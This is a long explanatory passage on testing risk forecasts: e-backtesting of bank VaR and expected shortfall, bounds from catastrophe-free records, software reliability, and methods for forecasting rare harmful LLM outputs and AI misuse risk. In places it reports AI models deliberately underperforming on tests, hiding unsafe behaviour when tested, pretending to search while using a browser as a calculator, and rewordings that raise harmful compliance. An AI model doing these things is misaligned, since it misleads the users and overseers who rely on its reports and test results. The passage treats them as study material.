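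Kratz and colleagues found that these tests are better at detecting a model with the wrong tail than one that ignores changes in volatility. In one simulation, a forecaster estimated VaR from the last 500 days of losses without adjusting for current market conditions. The four-level tests rejected this method only 40% to 45% of the time after 1,000 days. The tests use the number of losses in each band but not their timing, so detecting clusters of losses requires a separate test.

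### E-backtesting

All the tests described so far assume that the supervisor fixes the length of the record in advance. A supervisor who checked the results every day and acted as soon as they looked bad would raise false alarms far more often than the stated rate, because each check is another chance for a sound model to fail by bad luck. But waiting until the end of the year may leave a bank with too little capital for months.

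E-backtesting, which Wang, Wang and Ziegel published in *Management Science* in 2026, avoids this problem. It relies on e-values, which are non-negative numbers that average at most 1 if the forecast is high enough. Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, give the e-value for a loss L, a VaR forecast v and an ES forecast r:

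e = max(L − v, 0) / ((1 − α)(r − v))

The numerator is the amount by which the loss exceeded the VaR, and the denominator is the average excess that the forecasts imply. On a day without an exception, e is zero.

The supervisor then runs an imaginary betting account that starts at 1. Each day, the supervisor stakes a share λ of the account on the forecast being too low, which multiplies the account by 1 − λ + λe. The supervisor can change λ from day to day but must choose it before seeing that day's loss. If the forecasts are adequate, the account doesn't grow on average, and it has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10 and at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The supervisor can therefore check the account every day and stop the test at any time.

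For example, suppose a bank reports a 97.5% VaR of $6 million and an ES of $10 million, and the supervisor stakes 1% of the account each day. A day without an exception multiplies the account by 0.99. A loss of $12 million gives e = 6/(0.025 × 4) = 60, which multiplies the account by 1.59. If the bank has one exception of this size every 40 days, its true ES is $12 million, and the account grows by about 7% in each 40-day period. It reaches 10 after about 1,280 trading days, or five years. If the exceptions are $10 million, as the bank forecast, the account shrinks by about 6% in each period.

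### How much data e-backtesting needs

The 10% and 5% guarantees hold for every loss distribution and every length of record, so the test is more cautious than it needs to be in ordinary conditions. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, recommend lower thresholds that the statistician Glenn Shafer suggested, such as 3.5 for a false-alarm rate of about 5%. In their simulation of correct forecasts for normally distributed losses, 3.7% of the accounts reached 3.5 within 1,000 days. These lower thresholds do not carry the same guarantee.

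They then measured how many days the test needs for an 80% chance of detecting forecasts of 99% ES that are too low. The table uses the threshold of 3.5, and the heavier-tailed losses follow a Student's t with five degrees of freedom:

| Error in the forecasts | Normal losses | Heavier-tailed losses |
|---|---|---|
| VaR and ES both 20% too low | 384 days | 1,371 days |
| VaR and ES both 10% too low | 1,708 days | More than 6,000 days |
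| VaR correct, gap between VaR and ES half its true size | 3,670 days | 4,406 days |

Six thousand trading days is about 24 years. For normal losses, the 99% ES is only slightly above the VaR, so halving the gap lowers the ES forecast by just 6%, which helps explain why the result in the last row looks so bad.

The amount of data needed also depends heavily on the tail level, because only exceptions can raise the account. Oestmann and Dickhaus examined an idealised case in which the bank forecasts VaR correctly, all exceptions are the same size and the forecast gap between VaR and ES is half of what it should be. Reaching an 80% chance of detecting this error took 216 trading days for 95% ES, 1,137 for 99% ES and 12,139 for 99.9% ES. Each period contains about 11 or 12 exceptions, but at the 99.9% level a bank would need nearly 50 years to accumulate them.

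### Testing expected shortfall without a value-at-risk forecast

The guarantee for e-backtesting assumes that the reported VaR is correct. Wang and Yu show that an estimated VaR can't simply replace it, because any error raises the average e-value above 1 even if the ES forecast is right. They also cite a proof that no e-value calculated from only a loss and its ES forecast can work for every distribution with a finite mean. Counting losses above the ES forecast doesn't work either, because losses can become larger without becoming more frequent.

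Their solution is to run many betting accounts at once, one for each VaR that might be correct, and to report the lowest balance. If the forecasts are adequate, the account with the true VaR is unlikely to grow large, and the lowest balance can't exceed that account's. For financial data, they assume VaR follows a standard type of time-series model, in which each day's average loss and volatility depend on recent days, and they search over the model's possible settings. They also require the reported ES to exceed the VaR by a small margin.

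Not knowing the VaR reduces the test's power. The table shows how often the account reached 10 when a bank reported 90% of its true 97.5% ES and each day's loss was independent of the others. Both versions used the same stakes:

| Losses | Days | VaR unknown | VaR known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 250 | 11% | 30% |
| Normal | 1,000 | 60% | 84% |
| Heavy-tailed | 250 | 2% | 4% |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000 | 9% | 14% |

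When losses have heavy tails, even a supervisor who knew the true VaR would usually fail to detect the shortfall after four years. The heavy tails hinder detection more than the missing forecast does.

Wang and Yu also tested forecasts for the NASDAQ Composite index from January 2005 to December 2021. With forecasts that assumed normally distributed shocks, their account reached 10 on day 363, around the middle of 2006. Three versions of the original method, which also used the VaR forecasts, took between 480 and 714 days to reach 10. The methods also differed in how stakes were chosen and how much past data they started with, which may explain why the test with less information was faster. When Wang and Yu used forecasts from a better-fitting skewed distribution and raised the ES by 10%, the account stayed below 5 under every method for all 17 years.

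### Losses that no backtest would catch

The sample sizes above all depend on an assumed loss distribution. Oestmann and Dickhaus prove that without such an assumption, no number of days guarantees that e-backtesting will probably detect an ES forecast that is too low. For any length of record and any degree of underestimation, they can construct losses for which the test will probably miss the underestimate.

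In their construction, the loss equals the VaR forecast on almost every day and is enormous on the rest. If the enormous loss has a 1 in 100,000 chance each day, a 1,000-day record has a 99% chance of containing none. Without one, the e-value is zero every day and the account never rises above its starting value, even if the true ES is a thousand times the forecast.

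## What a record with few or no catastrophes can show

A bank supervisor gets about 250 outcomes a year and still misses many bad risk models. Someone checking a yearly limit on catastrophic AI risk gets one outcome a year for each AI model, and it will nearly always be that no catastrophe happened, so the record can rule out only very high risks.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe every year. The chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would still occur 5% of the time:

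(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the 3/n rule to surgeons who read about an operation with no complications so far. The rule works well when n, the number of operations, is above 30. The table gives the exact number of model-years (one model in use for one year) without a catastrophe that would support a limit with 95% confidence.

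| Limit on yearly risk | Quiet model-years needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 29,956 |

After ten years without a catastrophe, the bound is 26%, and after one year it is 95%. These are the highest risks the record leaves plausible, not estimates of the actual risk. A regulator who used them as estimates would rate every new model as more dangerous than every old one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds can backfire in later calculations and advises that it is "better to be candid than conservative". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism.

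Counting smaller units of use does not help. A billion harmless conversations imply a risk per conversation below about 3 in a billion, but that still allows about three catastrophes in the next billion.

### Pooling ten developers

If ten developers each run one model, they accumulate ten model-years every calendar year. Thirty calendar years without a catastrophe would then support a limit of 1% per model-year, and about 3,000 years would support a limit of 1 in 10,000.

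This calculation assumes that all ten models are equally risky. Without that assumption, thirty catastrophe-free years only limit the models' combined risk to about 10% a year. That averages about 1% per model, but one careless developer could account for the full 10%.

The models must also fail independently. If a shared flaw would make them all fail together, ten models going a year without a catastrophe is no more informative than one model doing so, and supporting a 1% limit again takes 300 calendar years.

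### A sequential test of a 0.1% claim

Suppose a developer claims that its model's yearly risk is at most 0.1%, and a critic thinks it is 1%. A regulator can keep a running e-value, like the betting account in e-backtesting, that starts at 1. Each year, the regulator multiplies it by the probability of that year's outcome at 1% risk, divided by its probability at 0.1%:

- A catastrophe multiplies the evidence by 0.01/0.001 = 10.
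- A quiet year multiplies it by 0.99/0.999 ≈ 0.991.

As in e-backtesting, the regulator can reject the claim at the 5% level as soon as the evidence reaches 20. Oestmann and Dickhaus trace this rule to an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939.

One catastrophe can raise the evidence to at most 10, so the regulator needs at least two to reject the developer's claim. Two are enough if there have been no more than 177 quiet years, after which the regulator needs a third. If the critic is right, the chance of at least two catastrophes is only 0.4% in the first ten years and 54% in the first 179. If the developer is right, it would still take about 331 quiet years for the evidence to favour 0.1% over 1% by a factor of 20.

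The regulator could test the claim against a risk of 10% instead. A catastrophe would then multiply the evidence by 100, and one in the first 16 years would be enough to reject the claim. But each quiet year would multiply the evidence by 0.901, so a catastrophe after 40 quiet years would bring it to only 1.5. The regulator has to choose between these tests before seeing the record.

### Why expected shortfall needs more data

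A limit on expected shortfall (ES) is harder to test because ES also depends on how severe the catastrophes are. The model in the running example has a 0.5% yearly chance of a catastrophe, which costs $1 billion four times out of five and $1 trillion otherwise. Its 99% ES is $100.4 billion.

It would take 600 years on average to observe three catastrophes, and there is a 51% chance that all three would cost $1 billion each. An analyst who knew the true frequency but took the average loss from that record would calculate a 99% ES of $0.5 billion, about 200 times too low. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one trillion-dollar loss, the analyst would need a record of 14 catastrophes, which would take about 2,800 years to accumulate.

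Historical disasters present the same difficulty. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) examined 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The average death toll was 4.9 million, but the median was 76,000. The power law they fitted to the largest epidemics had an infinite mean, which is impossible for death tolls because no disease can kill more people than are alive.

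A sample of a few dozen events will usually contain none of the largest that are possible, although these contribute much of the true mean. "Tail risk of contagious diseases" estimates the mean death toll of epidemics in a way that allows for this. An epidemic can't kill more people than the world's population, so the paper rescales death tolls to put that limit at infinity, fits a curve to the rescaled data and converts the result back. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, this gives a mean of 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record.

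They had used the same method on data from 565 wars and other conflicts in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015). The estimated mean was between 1.85 and 2.88 times the sample mean, depending on the cut-off for including a conflict. They note that a mean above a cut-off corresponds to expected shortfall (ES), so an ES calculated directly from past losses would probably also be too low.

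These corrections assume that the fitted curve still holds for disasters larger than any on record. The epidemic data also leave it very uncertain how heavy the tail is. The estimated tail parameter is 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, and any value of 1 or more means an infinite mean. The direction of the error is more certain than its size. For AI, there are fewer catastrophes to fit than the 72 in the epidemic data.

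Cirillo and Taleb also questioned the claim that the decades since the Second World War show a decline in war. Conflicts with at least five million deaths occurred about 93 years apart on average, or 35 years apart if death tolls are scaled to today's population. If such wars happen at random, the chance of sixty years without one is 52% using the first average and 18% using the second. Neither probability is low enough to show that the risk has fallen.

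### Proving very high reliability by testing

Software engineers ran into this problem with aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer with almost no prior knowledge of a program that has run for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another s hours is then

t / (t + s)

A program that has run for some time without failing has only an even chance of running that long again without failing, if nothing else is known about it. By this reasoning, a model that has gone two years without causing a catastrophe has an even chance of causing one in the next two. Few people would believe that, and Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that such complete ignorance is unrealistic. But any greater confidence in the model has to come from something other than its record.

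They then asked how confident an observer would have to be before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program had an even chance of running for a million hours. In one example, the observer had to put that chance at 46% beforehand, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated that testers running one copy of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission would wait, on average, over a million years to see it fail. Running 10,000 copies would shorten the average wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate reliably.

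Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the testing enough to make it practical. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first bug fix and on under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target failure rate after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

They found an exception: testing takes only 16 days if a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. AI developers can also run many prompts quickly, but these tests show only what the model writes, not whether someone uses the answer to cause a catastrophe. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made much longer tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test conditions and the method of judging the answers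 can be trusted.

Aviation and nuclear regulators responded differently. The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours did not cover software faults, and the certification guidance of the time set no numerical limit for them because nobody could verify one. Under British nuclear guidance, assessors could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plant designers who needed a lower risk had to add separate protection. The nuclear rule seems the better model for AI because it keeps the numerical limit and restricts how much risk reduction a developer can attribute to any one safeguard.

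### What prior evidence adds

Before release, a developer will usually know something about a model from its design and tests. The simplest way to include this knowledge is to count it as b extra quiet years, which changes the rule of three to 3/(n + b). Browne considers this version a reasonable alternative in the published *Comments and Replies* on the informative-priors article. After ten quiet years, a claim of 1 in 10,000 would require prior evidence equivalent to another 29,990 quiet years.

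Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for less detailed beliefs. An assessor states only how likely the system is to meet its engineering goal, and the method then uses the least favourable probabilities consistent with that statement. They applied it to self-driving cars, with the goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers, and asked how many miles without a death would give 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers:

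| Approach | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| Classical statistics, no prior evidence | 275 million |
| 90% prior confidence that the cars meet the goal | 69 million |
| 10% prior confidence that the cars meet the goal | 476 million |

The same formula applies to AI. Suppose a developer's goal is a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and a regulator wants 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%. With 90% prior confidence that the model meets the goal, 75 years without a catastrophe are enough, compared with 299 under the rule of three. With 10% prior confidence, it takes 517 years.

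Prior evidence can therefore shorten the wait by centuries, but most of the confidence comes from the prior. Someone who is 90% sure that a model meets the engineering goal is already at least 90% sure that its risk is below 1%, so 75 years without a catastrophe add only five percentage points. Zhao and colleagues show that, with only this kind of prior belief, no amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the goal.

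### Why the AI record is worse than the arithmetic

All these figures depend on the assumption that the risk stays the same from year to year. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that AI alignment lacks the stable conditions, well-defined failures and data on past frequencies that a specific numerical target needs.

Suppose that the yearly risk starts at 0.01% and doubles every year as models improve. The chance of no catastrophe in the first ten years is 90%, but the risk in the eleventh year is 10%. Ten years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence about the risk in the eleventh. Attackers can raise the risk even if the model stays the same, because they learn from failed attempts and share methods that work. Navaie adds that a model may hide unsafe behaviour during testing, so a passed test can be misleading.

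Developers also replace their models often, and it is unclear how much of an old model's record should count towards a new one. Zhao and colleagues considered a car whose first version had driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim in the table. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no more dangerous, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million miles of testing, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the first version needed. Few AI developers could be 99% sure that a more capable model is no more dangerous than the last one.

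Safeguards create a different problem because they change the outcome that analysts are trying to forecast. If a high risk estimate leads a developer to block certain requests and no catastrophe follows, the estimate may have been wrong or the block may have worked. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe the same difficulty with emergency braking, since a safe stop does not show that the car needed to brake. Engineers can work out what the car would have hit from its speed and position, but nobody can work out as reliably what an attacker would have done with an answer that the model refused to give. Forecasters can at least state which safeguards their estimate assumes, so that a later change in safeguards does not count for or against their forecast.

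The record may not attribute a catastrophe to AI even when AI helped cause it. Investigators of a disease outbreak might never learn that the people who caused it had used a language model. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises that when a study reports no serious harm from a drug, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If investigators would trace only one in five AI-caused catastrophes back to AI, the upper bound rises from 3/n to 15/n, and supporting a 1% limit takes about 1,500 model-years with no recorded AI catastrophe.

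Extinction would leave no one to keep a record. If the yearly risk of extinction were 1%, humanity would have a 5% chance of surviving for 299 years. The survivors could then apply the rule of three and conclude with 95% confidence that the risk was below 1%. The method should be wrong in only 5% of cases, but here those are the only cases in which anyone is alive after 299 years to use it. For the same reason, a forecaster who put the risk of extinction at zero would have a perfect score whenever anyone could calculate it.

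### When the argument is more likely to fail than the system

Since outcomes cannot confirm a very small risk, a developer has to support it with an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, separate the two possibilities. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

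A risk assessment provides only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its reasoning is correct. The overall probability is P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | ¬A)P(¬A), where the second term covers the case in which the reasoning is wrong. When P(X | A) is tiny, the second term can be far larger than the first.

Suppose a safety case puts a model's yearly chance of causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe at one in a million. Reviewers think there is a 5% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, perhaps because the model deliberately did badly on the tests. If there is such a flaw, they put the risk at 1 in 200. Then:

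P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.005 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00025

The risk is about 1 in 4,000, or 250 times the developer's figure. This raises the 99% ES from $100 million to about $25 billion. With a limit of $1 billion, the model would pass on the developer's figure but fail on the reviewers'. If the developer refined its calculation to one in a billion, the total risk would hardly change, whereas halving the chance of a flaw would almost halve it.

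The 5% is a guess, but there is some evidence on how often careful work goes wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, though many were rounding or copying mistakes.

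Ord and colleagues point out that when a claimed risk is close to zero, the true risk could be much higher but hardly any lower. This is their reply to the objection that a flawed argument might just as easily have overstated the risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence on its own.

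The correction matters much less for large estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the probabilities of disaster claimed for AI are "very far from tiny". If an analyst puts the risk at 10%, a small chance that the analysis is wrong could raise or lower that figure, but will usually change it little. Safety cases that claim a very low risk need this kind of scrutiny most.

A second, independent argument can reduce the risk. If it also has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%, and the model's risk falls to about 1 in 74,000. This requires that the two arguments not depend on the same assumption. Littlewood and Strigini report that when separate teams wrote versions of the same program, the versions failed together more often than independence would imply, partly because the same inputs were difficult for all the teams. Two safety arguments could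 also fail together if both relied on tests that the model had learned to recognise.

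## Testing the parts of a risk estimate

Developers can't wait for enough catastrophes to test an estimate of catastrophic risk, but they can test some of the numbers that go into it. An estimate for AI misuse might combine how often a model gives dangerous help, how often attackers succeed with that help and how much damage they then do. Developers have plenty of data on model behavior, since a popular model answers millions of questions a day. They have much less data on attacks, and for the largest losses they have little besides expert opinion.

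### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A developer might test a model on a few thousand prompts before release, while users will send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test. Because a language model can answer the same prompt safely one time and harmfully the next, the method estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This distinguishes a prompt that fails once in 10,000 tries from one that fails once in a billion, though both will look safe in an ordinary test.

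The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n should reach, and convert that score back to a probability.

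The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, and implies that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, so extending the line gives 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should then fail about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for the worst of the 1,000 test prompts.

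Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models, with prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to make forecasts for much larger sets, and compared their forecasts with those from a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

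| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger set | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, is large, but most forecasts did better. For the highest elicitation probability, 72% were within a factor of ten. Underestimates are the worse error in a safety test, and the method underestimated this probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution.

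Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because this takes little computation. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

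### When the test misses the worst kind of prompt

Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the larger set from the same source, and extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, and counted a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models they tested.

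They attribute the errors to chance, to tails that curve away from the straight line and to kinds of prompt missing from the test. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of prompts belonged to an unusually effective kind. A test of 44 random prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of that kind, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, fitting a better curve to the 44 scores would not help, because those scores carry no information about the missing kind.

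Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the forecasting method, training it further with a penalty on the forecast's error. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords held out of training, which means the error itself fell by a factor of about eight. For an agent that had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, the squared error fell by a factor of 14. A version of the training meant to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

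A model with a predictable tail is not necessarily safer. When the researchers trained without a constraint on risk, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method avoids this by blocking changes that would raise a risk score. They also checked that the model had not learned to leak the password later in its answer, where the score would miss it. In 8,064 longer answers from each version of one model, the original leaked the password 388 times and the trained version never did.

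### Measuring rare behaviour with fewer samples

To measure a failure that happens once in 10,000 answers, a developer would normally have to sample tens of thousands of answers to the same prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced this number with importance sampling. They sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model, then give each harmful answer a weight:

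weight = probability of the answer under the original model / probability under the less safe version

The estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers divided by the number of samples. If 10% of the samples are harmful and each of those is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is 0.1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. These estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the direct estimates used 10,000 answers per prompt, and at a rate of 1 in 10,000 those would contain only one harmful answer on average. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of estimates far below that rate.

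Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to comply with a harmful request. For one request, the most effective of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 model would comply from about one in a million to 19%. A developer who measured that chance precisely for the original wording alone would still have a poor idea of the risk in use.

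Outside researchers usually cannot build a less safe version of a commercial model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires only sending prompts and reading answers. The method starts with 1,000 random prompts, keeps the tenth with the most extreme answers, searches for similar prompts whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeats. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, it kept the most extreme tenth three times, and 33.5% of the last group of prompts then produced an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability that a random prompt produces such an answer is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of random prompts would have produced only about one such answer.

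In four setups where Eshra and colleagues also sampled directly, their average estimates fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. However, using a different model to generate the random prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. They call their figures "controlled reference measures" and warn against reading them as rates in actual use. The behaviours they measured, very long and very repetitive answers, mostly waste computing power.

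### Forecasting behaviour after release

OpenAI has come closer to a real backtest. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recent conversations with an older model, removed the last answer from each and had a new, unreleased model write its own. An automated grader then counted how often each of 20 types of misbehaviour appeared, such as disallowed sexual content or lying to the user about tools. After release, the same grader counted the same types of misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model.

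The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times bigger.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they looked at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They also chose their score in advance and compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts, which makes this a comparative backtest like those proposed for banks.

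The simulation was more accurate than a forecast based on prompts that had caused trouble before (p = 0.047), but not more accurate than assuming that each type of misbehaviour would be as common as it had been with the previous model. It did better than that assumption for 11 of the 20 types, but its average score was no better. In the three-zone scheme for comparing bank models, this second result would fall in the yellow zone.

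Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between the two models, which favours a forecast of no change. The simulation had a smaller error than that forecast for eight of the 11 types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is encouraging, but nobody knows before release which rates will change. Selecting those types afterwards also biases the comparison against a forecast of no change, just as judging forecasters only after disasters favours those who exaggerate the risk.

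The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulation and the live product. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

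This kind of test would miss some failures. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The main study also left out business accounts, coding agents and software that connects to the models directly. The same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome, so a type of deception it cannot detect would make both figures too low, and the forecast would still look accurate.

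Outsiders can run a weaker version of the test on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 when Williams and colleagues used OpenAI's own recent data.

### From a harmful answer to harm

Even a perfect forecast of a model's behaviour leaves most of the risk estimate untested. Suppose a model has a billion conversations a year and gives dangerous help in one of every ten million, which is about 100 dangerous answers a year. If one in 10,000 of those answers leads to a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 1%. If one in a million does, the risk is 0.01%. Tests of the model can establish how many dangerous answers it gives, but not how often those answers lead to a catastrophe.

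They provide even less information about severity. Jones and colleagues extrapolate a tail of probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, whereas losses have no such limit. Two models with identical elicitation probabilities would have very different ES if the worst attack cost $1 billion with one and $1 trillion with the other, perhaps because the second could also help the attacker reach more targets.

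### From benchmark scores to losses

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* tries to fill in the missing links, mainly for cyberattacks. The researchers build each estimate in six steps:

1. They choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. They break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the steps an attack requires and the damage if it succeeds.
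3. They estimate these quantities without AI, using historical data where they can.
4. They match each quantity to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for AI models.
5. They ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. They combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the result.

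For each question, the experts give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. They then discuss and revise their answers. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work, so the researchers also tried using a language model to simulate five cybersecurity experts.

If an attack needs k steps, its chance of success is the product of their probabilities:

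P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Suppose 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, and every attempt needs five steps, each with a 20% chance of success if the earlier steps have succeeded. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, so the 1,000 attempts produce an average of 0.32 successes a year. If each success causes $500 million in harm, the expected harm is $160 million a year.

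Analysts could check some of these numbers against outside evidence:

| Part of the estimate | Possible check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers and attempts | Counts from security firms | Other causes can also change the number of attacks |
| Success at each step | Trials that compare people with and without AI | Trials are expensive and soon out of date |
| Damage per success | Incident reports | Few reports involve AI, and very large losses are rare |
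| Experts' reading of benchmarks | Other experts or similar benchmarks | They may all make the same mistake |

So far, the checks in the methodology paper mostly test consistency. The researchers secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and he objected to all three. The language model's estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points when the researchers switched between two similar benchmarks. These results suggest that the expert was paying attention and that the language model was stable, but they don't show that either was right. The researchers acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

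They hope to register predictions before trials of AI assistance. Security firms could also check a prediction from one of their risk models, which is that once AI models master a benchmark called BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks in which it both locks the victim's data and threatens to publish it. If no increase followed, that would count against the risk model. An increase would be weaker evidence in its favour, because AI models and criminal tactics are changing at the same time.

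The simulation produces a distribution of expected harm, which is easy to mistake for a distribution of losses. It varies the experts' estimates but leaves out the luck that makes one year worse than another. Suppose every expert put the yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack at exactly 0.1%. Every run would give an expected harm of $1 billion, so the average of the worst 1% of runs would also be $1 billion, while the 99% ES of the losses would be $100 billion. The researchers warn that their method probably underestimates total risk when losses have heavy tails, and they recommend modelling tail risks separately.

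### How errors in the parts reach the total

Because the step probabilities are multiplied together, small errors in each can produce a large error in the total. Suppose each of the five probabilities is wrong by a factor of two. If each error is equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, the total has a 62.5% chance of being wrong by a factor of two, a 31% chance of being wrong by a factor of eight and a 6% chance of being wrong by a factor of 32. If the five errors always go in the same direction, the total is always wrong by a factor of 32.

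Errors in the same direction are quite likely for AI. If a model deliberately does badly on tests, or the testers fail to bring out its full ability, every estimate based on its benchmark scores will be too low. According to the methodology paper, this possibility would probably outweigh every other uncertainty if the analysts included it.

The effect on the final figure also depends on the risk measure. The running example has a 0.4% chance of a $1 billion catastrophe and a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion one. Suppose both probabilities relied on a behaviour rate that was 21 times too low, as OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking was:

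| Measure | As reported | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least $1 billion | 0.5% | 10.5% |
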